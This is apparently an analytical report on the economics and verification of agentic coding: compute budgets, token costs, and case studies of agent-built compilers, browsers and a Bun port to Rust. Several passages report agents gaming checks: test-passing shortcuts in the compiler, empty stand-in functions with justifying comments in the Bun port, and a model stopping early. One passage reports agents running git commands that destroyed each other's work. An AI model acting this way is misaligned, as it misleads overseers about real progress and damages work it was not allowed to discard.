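$S$ is the number of solutions, $V$ is the number of times a model checks each one, and $\lambda$ is the length of a check relative to a solution. If checks are twice as long as solutions, then eight solutions with four checks each take as much compute as 72 solutions with no checks.

For a small Llama model on competition mathematics, taking the most common answer was more accurate at low budgets than using a model judge with the same amount of computing. The judge needed eight times as much computing to match the most common answer, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%. Judges helped more on the hardest problems, where the most common answer is often wrong. Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing the number of solutions faster than the number of checks per solution as the budget grows. Each time the checks per solution double, the number of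 solutions should grow by a factor of about 2.8 to 4.

These results don't transfer directly to code. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a harness can't pick the most common answer by matching text, although it could run all the programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs. Code can also be tested, and running tests uses almost no model tokens, so a harness with good tests can check every attempt.

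Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, directly tested how to divide tokens between the generator and the reviewer when writing code. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fixed number of tokens for each of 15 hard tasks and found that the pass rate rose with the generator's share. With 10,000 tokens per task, the model passed 93.3% of tasks under splits that favoured the generator and almost none under splits that favoured the reviewer. With so small a budget, a large review leaves too few tokens to write the program, so the result is weaker evidence about runs with millions of tokens.

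Reaching a solution also cost about 2.5 times less when the reviewer saw the output of a failing test than when it only re-read the code. Adding a linter, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns in source code, was no better than re-reading, because the bugs showed up only when the program ran. Independent attempts on the same budget, with the real tests used to choose among them, levelled off at 86.7%. The loop with a separate reviewer reached 100%, but so did a single agent with test feedback in some runs, and the difference was within chance. The separate reviewer's clearer advantage was that it used about 28% fewer tokens. The same tests were used for feedback and scoring, so the 100% doesn't show how the programs would do on tests they hadn't seen.

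Checking everything is not always the best use of a budget. On a set of mathematics problems, *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) reports 51.8% accuracy with 54 selective calls to a verifier, compared with 45.0% when 64 calls checked everything. Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, work out when to buy another check. They assign a value $R$ to a correct program (not the number of rounds here) and subtract the cost of every step. A full verification at cost $C_{\text{ver}}$ is worth buying only if the probability $b$ that the program is correct satisfies

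$$bR > C_{\text{ver}}$$

Suppose a correct program is worth $100, full verification costs $50, and the current program has a 40% chance of being correct. Verifying it would lose $10 on average. Now suppose a cheap model judge checks the program first, and that it passes 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones. If the program passes, its chance of being correct rises to 67%, and verification becomes worthwhile. If it fails, the chance drops to 9%, and the generator should try again. Verifying only when the judge passes the program gains $9 on average before the cost of the judge, so the judge is worth using if it costs less than $9.

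Papamarkou and colleagues compared this approach with fixed rules for six models on nine benchmarks. When full verification cost less than about a tenth of a correct program's value, the best rule was to verify everything. At moderate cost, a quick set of public tests was usually enough to decide which programs to verify. Combining several imperfect judges helped when verification cost about as much as a correct program was worth, or more. Most coding loops with a fast test suite fall in the lowest cost range. A cheap judge that screens programs before the full check is more useful when that check takes hours or needs a person.

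The method needs error rates from earlier tasks with known answers. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) covers teams that don't know how well scores that take little compute predict the result of full verification. These teams have to learn this while deciding whether to verify the programs they have or generate more.

### What runs cost in practice

The same job can cost very different amounts from one run to the next. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on each task, and the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, it used 30 times as many tokens. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) used ten runs per task and reports a typical ratio of 2.5. One task took between 1.4 million and 10.6 million input tokens with the same prompt and code. Anyone comparing two harnesses on one run each can easily mistake this variation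 for a real saving.

Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. Agents in the more expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Models also used more tokens on tasks that none of them could solve, so a token limit mainly stops work that was likely to fail anyway. Setting the limit takes some experience with similar tasks, because models predict their own token use poorly. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and the predictions were consistently too low.

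A fuller task description can reduce token costs. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cutting a full specification down to a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7%, with an increase on every task. But someone has to write the full specification, and that time counts toward $H$.

The largest published bill for a small team is Peter Steinberger's. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burns through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that he posted a screenshot showing $1,305,088.81 for 30 days in April and May 2026. About 100 Codex agents, run by a team of three, used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests. The bill comes to about $14,500 per person per day, compared with the $1,000 that McCarthy recommends at StrongDM. Steinberger works for OpenAI, which pays the bill, and he used a faster, more expensive mode.

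In his posts, Steinberger described the project as an attempt to find out how people would build software "if tokens don't matter". Much of the work he listed was evaluation. Agents reviewed every pull request, checked every commit for security problems and watched for drops in performance. His bill shows how much a team can spend on loops when it has no reason to economise, but he gave no count of the faults those agents caught, so it's unclear whether the spending was worthwhile.

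Agarwal and colleagues provide better evidence about ordinary engineers. They matched five weeks of token use by 404 engineers at JetBrains with the changes they saved to the company's code. The engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as the one at the 10th, and the heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of the total. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they saved only about 10% more changes.

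The other tokens weren't necessarily wasted. Up to about two fifths of the spending didn't vary with the number of changes that week, but engineers also used the agents for research, planning and data analysis. The number of changes also doesn't measure their quality. JetBrains had set no spending target, and the engineers chose how much to use the agents, so the 10% is not a forecast of the effect of a bigger budget.

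The other company figures that Agarwal and colleagues collect show a similar pattern. Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and its chief operating officer said that the link to shipped features "is not there yet". A company that ordered its engineers to double their merged pull requests got 2.09 times as many, but its token bill rose at least twenty-fold. Salesforce has set minimum monthly spending targets, while Amazon shut down a leaderboard of token use after reports that employees were inflating their numbers. Analytics companies report even steeper rises in cost per pull request, but they sell tools for tracking such costs and disclose only part of their methods.

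### When an evaluator pays for itself

An evaluator pays when the faults it removes would cost more than its tokens and false alarms. Let $q$ be the share of programs that are wrong, $f$ the false acceptance rate and $r$ the false rejection rate. $L$ is the extra cost of a fault that gets through, compared with fixing it now, $A$ is the cost of a false alarm, and $E$ is the cost of evaluating one program. The evaluator is worth using if

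$$q(1-f)L > E + (1-q)\,r\,A$$

In Microsoft's study of code review, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs at about $3 per review. Suppose 5% of a team's pull requests contain a bug, the model raises a false alarm on 30% of the others, and each false alarm costs $20 in developer time. Reviews and false alarms then cost an average of $8.70 per pull request. The model pays for itself if a bug that gets through costs at least $242 more than one caught in review.

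False alarms make up about two thirds of that $8.70. If the reviews were free, the break-even point would fall to $159. If they still cost $3 but raised false alarms on only 10% of the correct pull requests, it would fall to $136. A more expensive judge can therefore be cheaper overall if it wastes less of the developers' time.

The rule also accounts for Rajasekaran's experience with Opus 4.6. As the generator improves, $q$ falls, so the same evaluator finds fewer faults for the same money and has more correct programs that it could wrongly reject. The hardest term to estimate is $L$. A broken button in a prototype may waste a few minutes, while a hole in access-control software could cost the team more than it has ever spent on tokens.

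## Large programs built from scratch

In early 2026, Anthropic, Cursor and OpenAI each published an account of a large program that agents had written from an empty repository. In most experiments, loops write short functions, and a test suite can cover nearly everything the code should do. A compiler, a browser or a complete product does far more than its evaluators can check, and its parts have to work together.

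| | Anthropic's C compiler | Cursor's browser | OpenAI's internal product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mainly GPT-5.2 | Codex, at first with GPT-5 |
| Duration | Two weeks | One week for the main run | Five months |
| Lines of code | About 100,000 | Over a million | About a million |
| People in charge | One researcher | One engineer | Three engineers, later seven |
| Main evaluators | Test suites and GCC | Rust's compiler, screenshots and a judge agent | Agent reviewers, tests and automatic rules |
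| Public code | Yes | Yes | No |

### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini asked his 16 agents to write an optimising, GCC-compatible compiler that used no existing compiler code, supported several kinds of processor and could build Linux. He specified a few parts of the design and left the rest to the agents. They had no internet access. He had given the same task to models throughout the Claude 4 series. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

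The evaluators were test suites, builds of real programs and a comparison with GCC. No agent managed the others. An agent claimed a task by writing a file in a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same one, the version-control system made the second choose another task. Most agents worked on the next obvious problem, but a few had standing jobs, such as merging duplicated code, speeding up the compiler or criticising its design.

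The project's own description, *Claude's C Compiler*, says a human wrote test cases but never debugged with Claude or commented on the code's quality. But Carlini did a lot of work on the tests and the harness during the two weeks, and at its hardest point the project depended on his idea of using GCC to divide up the kernel work. The description also advises against using the compiler, because nobody has validated it.

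The finished compiler can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiles SQLite, PostgreSQL, Redis, FFmpeg and the game Doom, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86, because that stage needs 16-bit code of at most 32 kilobytes and the new compiler's version takes over 60. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.

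He also reports that the compiled programs run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisation turned off. He tried hard to remove several of these limitations, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that already worked. He concluded that the compiler was close to the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

Outsiders soon found more problems. Within hours of the release, a user reported that the example in the project's instructions wouldn't compile on a new installation of Fedora or Ubuntu, because the compiler couldn't find two standard files. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) describes an attempt to build Linux 6.9 for x86, with GCC handling the 16-bit stage and the files written in assembly language. The new compiler compiled all 2,844 C files without an error, but the final step, linking them together, produced 40,784 errors. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carlini's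 result, because the independent test seems to have used the new compiler's own assembler for the C files, whereas his demonstration used GCC's.

#### How slow the compiled programs are

harshanu.space also compiled the database SQLite with both compilers and ran 42 operations on each version. Both gave the same answers. GCC's version took 10.3 seconds without optimisation, and the new compiler's took two hours and six minutes, or 737 times as long.

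A single query caused nearly all of this difference. It took 7,432 seconds in the new compiler's version and 0.047 in GCC's, a ratio of about 158,000. harshanu.space attributes the ratio to a modest slowdown that compounds over a billion repetitions, but repetition can't compound a slowdown. If each repetition takes ten times as long, a billion of them also take ten times as long. And no processor could make a billion passes through SQLite's main routine in 0.047 seconds, so GCC's version must have answered the query with far less work. The new compiler may have mistranslated part of SQLite, making the program use a much slower method that still gave the right answer. Without this query, the new compiler's version would have been roughly ten times slower than GCC's.

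Results for other programs vary. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* reports that a simulator compiled with Claude's compiler ran 2.76 times slower than when compiled by GCC with optimisation on, but 12% faster than with optimisation off. Carlini's statement about speed therefore does not hold for every program. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with benchmark measurements, found that eight standard programs lost over 70% of their performance on average. One of the eight kept crashing on an Arm processor.

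Some of the optimisation code seems to do nothing. In the SQLite test, asking for more optimisation produced an identical file. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found code for a common optimisation that had no effect on the output in a few tests. A test suite that checks only what a compiled program prints would pass a compiler like this, because an optimisation that does nothing doesn't make the program print wrong results.

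#### Lattner's review and Regehr's test

Shape of Code, whose author has written several industrial compiler front ends, calls the source "surprisingly well written/organised". The compiler's main weakness, in his view, is that it accepts many invalid programs, such as ones that do arithmetic on a whole record or declare two variables with the same name in the same place. He blames the model's training data, which is mostly code that compiles. A more direct explanation is that the GCC test suite lacks such invalid programs.

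Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, a toolkit that many compilers depend on, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he calls the compiler a competent textbook implementation, like the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He was impressed that the agents kept the design coherent across a whole system. But he thinks they made several choices to pass tests instead of solving the general problem, and he predicts that the compiler won't work well far beyond its test suite.

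Regehr's fuzzing partly tests this prediction. If the compiler had been hopelessly specialised for its tests, Codex's 11 fixes would not have been enough to make it compile his random programs correctly. The prediction therefore seems too pessimistic for the part of C that those programs use, but the fuzzing doesn't show whether the design would support a good optimiser or new language features.

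Regehr describes the 11 bugs as the kind programmers make when they haven't read the C standard carefully. He doesn't think he ever found a similar bug in GCC, where most of the bugs his tools expose are in the optimiser. Yet he thinks many programmers couldn't write such a capable compiler in six months. He quotes George Necula, who expected to spend two weeks on a program for analysing C and was still fixing bugs a year later. Regehr thinks experts on production compilers wouldn't consider the agents' compiler even a useful prototype.

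The reviewers also disagree about how original the code is. Lattner writes that Claude "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust, and he sees nothing new in the design. He doesn't object, since he learned from GCC when he built the compiler Clang. Shape of Code reports that searches for some of the code's comments found no copies. "From scratch" here means that the agents had no existing compiler's source code to consult. The model had still learned from decades of such code, so a program with fewer public predecessors would be a harder test.

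### Cursor's browser

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, started building a browser called FastRender as a personal project in November 2025, and Cursor later adopted it as research. He wanted to test a harness for very large numbers of agents. A browser suited this because it is an enormous program with detailed public specifications, and anyone can see whether a page looks right.

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes two failed attempts to coordinate coding agents. Agents of equal rank first claimed tasks by locking a shared file, but they held the locks for too long, and 20 agents did the work of two or three. Without locks, they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin then divided the work between planners, which studied the code and created tasks, and workers, which each completed one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each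 cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh.

The workers got feedback from Rust's strict compiler and from comparing screenshots with reference images, and they could consult the official web specifications in the repository. This judge didn't check each change for correctness. Lin had also tried a separate agent for quality control and resolving conflicts, but removed it because it delayed the others more than it helped.

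He built the harness and wrote the instructions, which took a lot of experimentation. He thinks the prompts mattered more than either the harness or the choice of model. He also found that GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, a model specialised in code, and that Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. Once a run started, he could stop it but not redirect it.

In an interview described in Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin says that about 2,000 agents worked at once at the peak, with around 300 on each machine. He deliberately let them save code with small errors, such as a syntax mistake or a call to a function that another agent had just changed. Requiring every version to compile would have made thousands of agents wait for each other. Lin says the agents usually fixed such errors within a few versions, so errors didn't accumulate.

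Cursor's staff give different figures for the size of the result. Lin gives over a million lines in his article, and his colleague Jordan Topoleski puts it at 1.3 million lines in six days in R&D World. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced three million. They may have counted different files or at different times, but the disagreement is another reason not to measure achievement by lines of code.

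#### Did it work?

Cursor published its article on January 14, 2026, with a link to the code but no build instructions. Two days later, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the latest version failed with 34 errors and that none of the last 100 versions compiled cleanly. It concluded that the browser had apparently never been buildable.

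The test does not fully support that conclusion. The project had nearly 30,000 saved versions by January 23, and the agents made most of them during the week-long run, at an average of up to 180 an hour. A hundred versions could therefore cover little more than half an hour of work, so earlier ones may well have compiled. But the critic was right that Cursor had not identified any version that outsiders could run to confirm the screenshots. If a harness lets agents keep working despite errors, somebody has to repair and test a version before releasing it.

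Cursor soon added instructions, which Willison (2026), in his own *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed on January 19 to get a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, but its buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign appeared near one of them. His own website was legible, although a closing quotation mark appeared several times. He was impressed, and thought the obvious faults showed that the browser wasn't just a wrapper around somebody else's engine.

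The browser relied on other people's code in places, with HarfBuzz shaping the text, Skia drawing the graphics and Taffy handling two of the main page layout methods. Truell, however, had described the engine as written from scratch, including its layout, text shaping, painting and a custom JavaScript engine, according to Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. Willison considers HarfBuzz and Skia obvious choices, but thinks Taffy may conflict with the goal of writing a browser from scratch.

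The agents chose these libraries themselves, because Lin's instructions didn't say which parts they had to write. One agent imported QuickJS, a ready-made JavaScript engine, so it could keep working while others built a custom one. JavaScript didn't run in the version Lin demonstrated, because an agent had switched it off until the custom engine was ready. Many modern websites need JavaScript to work, so this is a much more serious problem than a badly drawn button.

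Cursor's replies were more modest than its announcement. Lin told Willison that he had never intended the browser for real use, accepted that the agents should perhaps have written some of the imported parts themselves, and said a new experiment was removing Taffy. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes another Cursor engineer, Jonas Nelle, as saying he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". Lin's follow-up article in February, *Towards self-driving codebases*, says Cursor had expected imperfections and calls the agents' work "almost entirely runnable". These replies fairly answer anyone who expected a rival to Chrome, but not the complaint that a working version was missing.

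#### One agent instead of thousands

The critic embedding-shapes then also built a browser, using a single Codex agent under close direction. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that after three days the browser consisted of 20,000 lines of Rust. It used no outside Rust libraries but relied on the operating system to display images and text. It showed Willison's website with everything in the right place except for one missing picture.

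The smaller project reached a similar visible result with at most about one fiftieth of the code, but Cursor's agents were attempting more, including a JavaScript engine, and there is no common test of the two browsers. Displaying a basic page is also an early step in building a browser, and the remaining features may be much harder. An engineer who directs a single agent can reject unnecessary code as it appears, whereas Lin couldn't intervene during a run. The million lines therefore don't show that a basic browser needs thousands of agents, or that the agents' output was worth fifty times as much as the smaller project's.

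### OpenAI's internal product

The third project is the only one with regular users. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that set out to build and ship a product without writing any code by hand. Starting in late August 2025, Codex wrote the application, its tests, its documentation and the tools around it. By February 2026, hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product, some daily, and a few people outside the company were testing it.

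An engineer describes a task, and Codex makes the change and reviews it. Other agents also review it, and Codex revises it until they all approve. People may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents now do almost all of the reviewing. Few checks can block a change. If a test fails unpredictably, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the work. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible on a slower project, but that here corrections take little effort and waiting wastes a lot of time.

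The engineers' main job was to make the product easy for agents to inspect and hard for them to damage. Progress was slow at first because Codex lacked the tools and structure it needed. As the agents sped up, the engineers couldn't test changes fast enough, so they enabled Codex to do more of the testing. It can start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser, and search its logs and performance measurements. An engineer can therefore set a goal, such as starting the service in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex can check whether it has met that goal.

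The team also imposed a strict structure. Each area of the product consists of fixed layers, and automatic checks reject code that connects them in the wrong direction. The error messages from these checks include instructions for fixing the problem, so Codex receives them when it needs them. The engineers moved design decisions from chat threads into the repository because agents couldn't see anything outside it. Lopopolo found that a short file pointing to other documents was more useful than one huge manual, which left the agent less room for the task and soon went out of date.

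Even with all this, Codex copied bad patterns along with good ones, and the team used to spend every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up what it called "AI slop". The team later wrote down its rules and assigned background agents to look for violations and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. The clean-up still takes some human time, but apparently much less.

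#### What the figures show

The repository reached about a million lines through roughly 1,500 pull requests, or about 670 lines each. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, or over 2,300 lines. Nobody could read that much code carefully every day and also do the rest of the job, so the product's quality depends heavily on the agents' reviews and the automatic checks.

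The team estimates that the project took about a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, but Lopopolo doesn't explain how the engineers arrived at this figure. At 3.5 pull requests a day, the project used around 430 days of engineers' time. If the estimate refers to that time, the same work by hand would have taken about 4,300 days, or roughly 18 years for one engineer. But engineers working by hand might have built the same product with much less code. The million lines include documentation and internal tools, and in some cases Codex rewrote parts of public libraries because that took less effort than working around their behaviour.

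The code isn't public, so outsiders can't test it as they tested the compiler and the browser. Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out in *Harness Engineering* that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. She adds that the safeguards in the article mostly concern the code's structure, and she finds no account of how the team verifies that the product does what it should.

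Lopopolo writes that, to fix a bug, Codex can reproduce it in the running application, record a video of the failure, make the repair and record a second video of the result. The videos are evidence about that bug, but they are little evidence about features nobody has complained about. Lopopolo doesn't report how many faults reached users or how often the agents' reviews missed something. Regular use by hundreds of people is good evidence that the product is useful, and there is no comparable evidence for the compiler or the browser. But OpenAI's staff can report problems directly to the team and may be more patient than paying customers.

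Böckeler points out that the team spent five months on its harness, which should caution anyone who expects quick results. Lopopolo agrees that the results depend on this work and that other projects shouldn't expect them without similar preparation. He also says the team doesn't yet know whether a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

### Do the same limits recur?

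Some of the same weaknesses appeared in later tests. The programs in *SpecBench* often had features that worked separately but not together, and Rajasekaran's music program had controls that did nothing, much like the compiler's optimisation settings. In each case, the agents had completed the part that the available checks covered.

Growing programs were also difficult to keep in order. New features broke old ones in the compiler, and OpenAI's agents spread bad patterns until the team wrote rules against them. In both cases, people had to notice the problem and add a check, and the agents could then do much of the repair.

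A better model can overcome some of these limits. Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler that could compile Linux, which Opus 4.5 had been unable to do, and Codex later fixed bugs that Opus 4.6 had left. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models, so the compiler's slow code and the browser's drawing errors are weak evidence of what Opus 5 or Fable 5.2 could build. Gaps in the evaluator are a more lasting problem. A newer model might well write a compiler that produces faster code without being asked, but a team that never measures speed would not know whether it had.

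## Existing programs rewritten against their own tests

A team that rewrites working software can reuse the old tests and check the new version against the old one, as Carlini checked his compiler against GCC. In May 2026, Claude agents used existing tests to translate Bun, a program of 535,496 lines, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days.

Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser, installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. Users download it over 22 million times a month. Claude Code runs on it, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the fullest account of Bun's port to Rust. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which also made the model he used for much of the work, an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5.

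### The reason for the port

A Zig programmer has to write explicit instructions to release memory the program no longer needs. If an instruction is missing, the program leaks memory. If the program releases the same memory twice (a double free) or keeps using it after releasing it, the program can crash or corrupt its data. Bun was especially prone to these bugs because it mixes manually released memory with JavaScript objects, which a garbage collector releases automatically. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many programs that would misuse memory. Sumner had considered a strict style guide for the Zig code, but reviewers would have had to enforce it, whereas a compiler reports errors every time it runs.

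He chose a mechanical translation that kept Bun's design, and translated everything at once because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the old and new code. The agents could use Bun's tests unchanged because its developers had written them in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript that Bun runs, so they didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. If the tests had been in Zig, the agents would have had to translate them too, and a mistake in a translated test could have hidden the same mistake in the program. On one version of Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks.

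### The guide and the trial

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide of about 600 lines. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes some of the guide's rules. One forbids several popular Rust libraries, because Bun manages its own input and output. Another forbids using raw pointers, which bypass Rust's memory checks, just to get rid of a compiler error.

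Rust often requires code to specify how long each piece of data stays valid, which the Zig code didn't do, so a workflow examined every field of every data structure. One agent traced how the program used the field and proposed a rule for it, two others looked for errors, and the results went into a table for later agents. Sumner read over the table and the guide.

He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 Zig files. An implementer translated each file, two reviewers compared the result with the original and the guide, and a fixer applied their corrections. A mistake in the guide would have affected hundreds of files, so it made sense to look for one before translating the rest.

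### The loop and a double free

The full port used about 50 of Claude Code's dynamic workflows, most of which repeated this cycle with different material:

| Stage | What the agents worked through | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1,448 Zig files | Reviewers, with the guide and table |
| Compilation | About 16,000 errors | Rust's compiler and reviewers |
| First runs | Bun's commands, such as `bun test` | Crash reports and reviewers |
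| Local tests | About 100 random test files at a time | Tests and reviewers |
| Full tests | Failures on six combinations of operating system and processor | The whole test suite |

The reviewers were also Claude, but each had its own context window. According to Sumner, a reviewer saw only the changes, not the implementer's reasoning, and was told to assume the changes were wrong and find out why.

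One of the bugs they caught was in the code that starts other programs. Bun reads another program's output through a pipe, then asks libuv, a C library, to close the pipe. Libuv does this with a delay:

1. Bun gives libuv the pipe's address in memory and asks it to close the pipe.
2. Libuv keeps the address for later, and Bun's code continues.
3. The block of Rust code that owns the pipe ends, so Rust releases the pipe's memory.
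4. A moment later, libuv uses the address, which now points to released memory.
5. Libuv calls a Bun function that releases the same memory again.

The code compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what a C library will do with an address. Zig wouldn't have released anything in step 3, so a translation that looked faithful introduced the kind of bug that Sumner wanted Rust to prevent. Calling `Box::leak` fixed the bug by turning off the automatic release, so that only the function in step 5 releases the memory.

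Sumner shows three bugs that the reviewers caught, all in code that had compiled. He doesn't say how many bugs they missed or how often they objected to correct code, so we can't compare his account with the measured error rates of model judges.

### False starts

About two minutes after the full translation began, one agent ran a git command that set aside all unsaved changes, another brought them back, and a third discarded them. Because the agents shared a folder, they were destroying each other's work. Sumner had Claude change the workflow to forbid every git command except one that saved a specific file. A separate copy of the repository for each agent would have filled the disk, so he then settled on four copies with 16 agents each. At their peak, the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

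The agents also misunderstood an instruction to get every part of the program to compile. They replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. The empty functions would have compiled, so this stage needed a second evaluator besides the compiler.

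The test suite also caused problems unrelated to the models. Some of Bun's tests start 10,000 processes or write gigabytes of data, and the machine crashed several times even after Sumner limited the memory and processing power that the tests could use. Once the full suite was running, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and on May 14 every test passed on all six platforms. Sumner reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests, and he checked that the tests were really running before he merged the code.

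### What Sumner did and what the tokens cost

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows, reading their output for problems and telling Claude how to change the loop. He also read much of the Rust code alongside the Zig original, checked that the reviewers were catching differences, and tried the finished program by hand. He couldn't have read all the new code, because the merged change added over a million lines, about 92,000 a day.

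When something went wrong, he changed the process that had produced the code instead of repairing the code by hand. With 64 agents doing similar work, one agent's mistake is likely to recur elsewhere, and a new instruction can prevent that. But he had to recognise which mistakes were general. He had worked on Bun since 2021, and had started it by porting part of another program to Zig by hand.

Before the merge, the agents used 5.9 billion new input tokens, 72 billion cached ones and 690 million output tokens. Sumner estimates that this would cost about $165,000 at list prices. Prices of $10 per million new input tokens, $1 per million cached tokens and $50 per million output tokens would give almost exactly that total. At those prices, re-reading cached text would be the largest expense, at $72,000. The agents read about 113 tokens for each one they wrote, close to the ratio in the worked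 example of a cached loop.

The total leaves out Sumner's pay and the machines that ran the tests. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the port by hand.

### After the merge

By July 8, users and developers had found 19 regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always runs the code inside its parentheses. Rust removes `debug_assert!` and everything inside it from release builds. One `debug_assert!` contained a call that tracked changed files, so Bun's automatic reloading failed in release builds for some projects.

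Another regression came from a temporary value left in the translated code. An agent had set the size of a block of memory to 64, and nobody replaced it. This cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached. At that limit, the program looked one place past the end of a list, an old mistake the agents had copied from the Zig code. Rust stopped the program with an error, but the old release builds for macOS and Linux had no such check and could have overwritten other data.

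The port also had about 27,000 lines marked `unsafe` in July, out of roughly 780,000, meaning Rust can't fully check them. Most unsafe blocks are a single line, typically a call to a C library or a pointer that came from C++. A mistake in one can corrupt memory used by the safe code around it. Since the merge, the team has run 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool. It has also fuzzed Bun's parsers about 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests.

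Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 17. Sumner reports that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison examined his own copy in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* (2026) and found Bun's unreleased version number and the names of 563 Rust files, which confirms that the port was in wide use. The software company Prisma also put it into production and found that it behaved better than the old release in the conditions that mattered to its service. Prisma still thought the unsafe code needed an audit and that people should rework the translated code in pieces small enough to understand.

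Ordinary users had to wait until August 20 for the first stable release, version 1.4. It came 14 weeks after the merge, almost nine times as long as the port itself took, although the team also added many features in that time. In its release notes, Bun (2026) reports over 2,900 fixed issues and lower memory and processor use. Those figures cover all changes since version 1.3, including a new memory allocator, so they don't measure the effect of Rust alone. Sumner counted 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version but not in the new one. That count is more relevant, but it includes repairs made after the translation.

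After the merge, Bun's developers kept a Claude Code session running that gave random inputs to new builds and compared the results with those from the last Zig version and from Node.js, a rival program. Version 1.4.1 in September fixed 202 more issues, according to Bun, and version 1.4.3 in October fixed 166. Neither number shows how many of the issues came from the port.

### The criticisms

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks how tests that missed so many bugs in the Zig code could be good enough to approve a million lines of "unreviewed" Rust. Two agents reviewed every line, but Kelley is right that no person did. His objection is strongest for behaviour that no test covered, as in the 19 regressions. It is weaker for the port as a whole, because the tests only had to show that the new version worked about as well as the old one. The old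 version had passed the same tests despite its bugs, and the Rust compiler also checked for some kinds of bug that the tests had missed.

Kelley also disputes how much of the improvement came from Rust. Sumner reports that Bun became 2–5% faster, partly because the compiler can now optimise across Rust and C++ code. Kelley replies that Zig has offered that kind of optimisation for as long as Bun has existed. He also says that the work to shrink Bun's program file had nothing to do with the port. Sumner credits the port with only part of the reduction, 3.8 to 6.8 MB, which he attributes mainly to overuse of a Zig feature in the old code. Kelley had warned the team about that feature for years, so Bun could have had some of this saving without changing languages.

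Two of Kelley's points are unresolved. Sumner says the team already fuzzed the Zig version around the clock, but Kelley says the team told him it wasn't fuzzing anything, and neither offers records that would settle it. Kelley also asks how long the Rust version takes to compile, which Sumner doesn't mention in his account. Kelley isn't a neutral critic, because he had a long-running dispute with Bun, whose regular donations to Zig had stopped. But he admits that he hadn't thought the technology was ready for such a port, and that Sumner succeeded.

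In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, the developer Tom Lockwood (2026) looks at the project's public records as of late July and objects to treating the port as finished for $165,000 when the team still hadn't released it. He guesses that the cost was approaching $800,000, but he assumes without evidence that the work was still costing $10,000 a day. Sumner had said that the $165,000 covered only the period before the merge, and Lockwood accepts that the team never claimed otherwise. Bun released the port in August but hasn't published a total cost that includes the later work and the test machines.

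Lockwood also found that open pull requests from Bun's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Piirainen reports in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the project had over 5,000 open pull requests of all kinds by mid-August. Many of these probably have nothing to do with the port, but the counts suggest that the agents were proposing changes faster than the project could accept or reject them.

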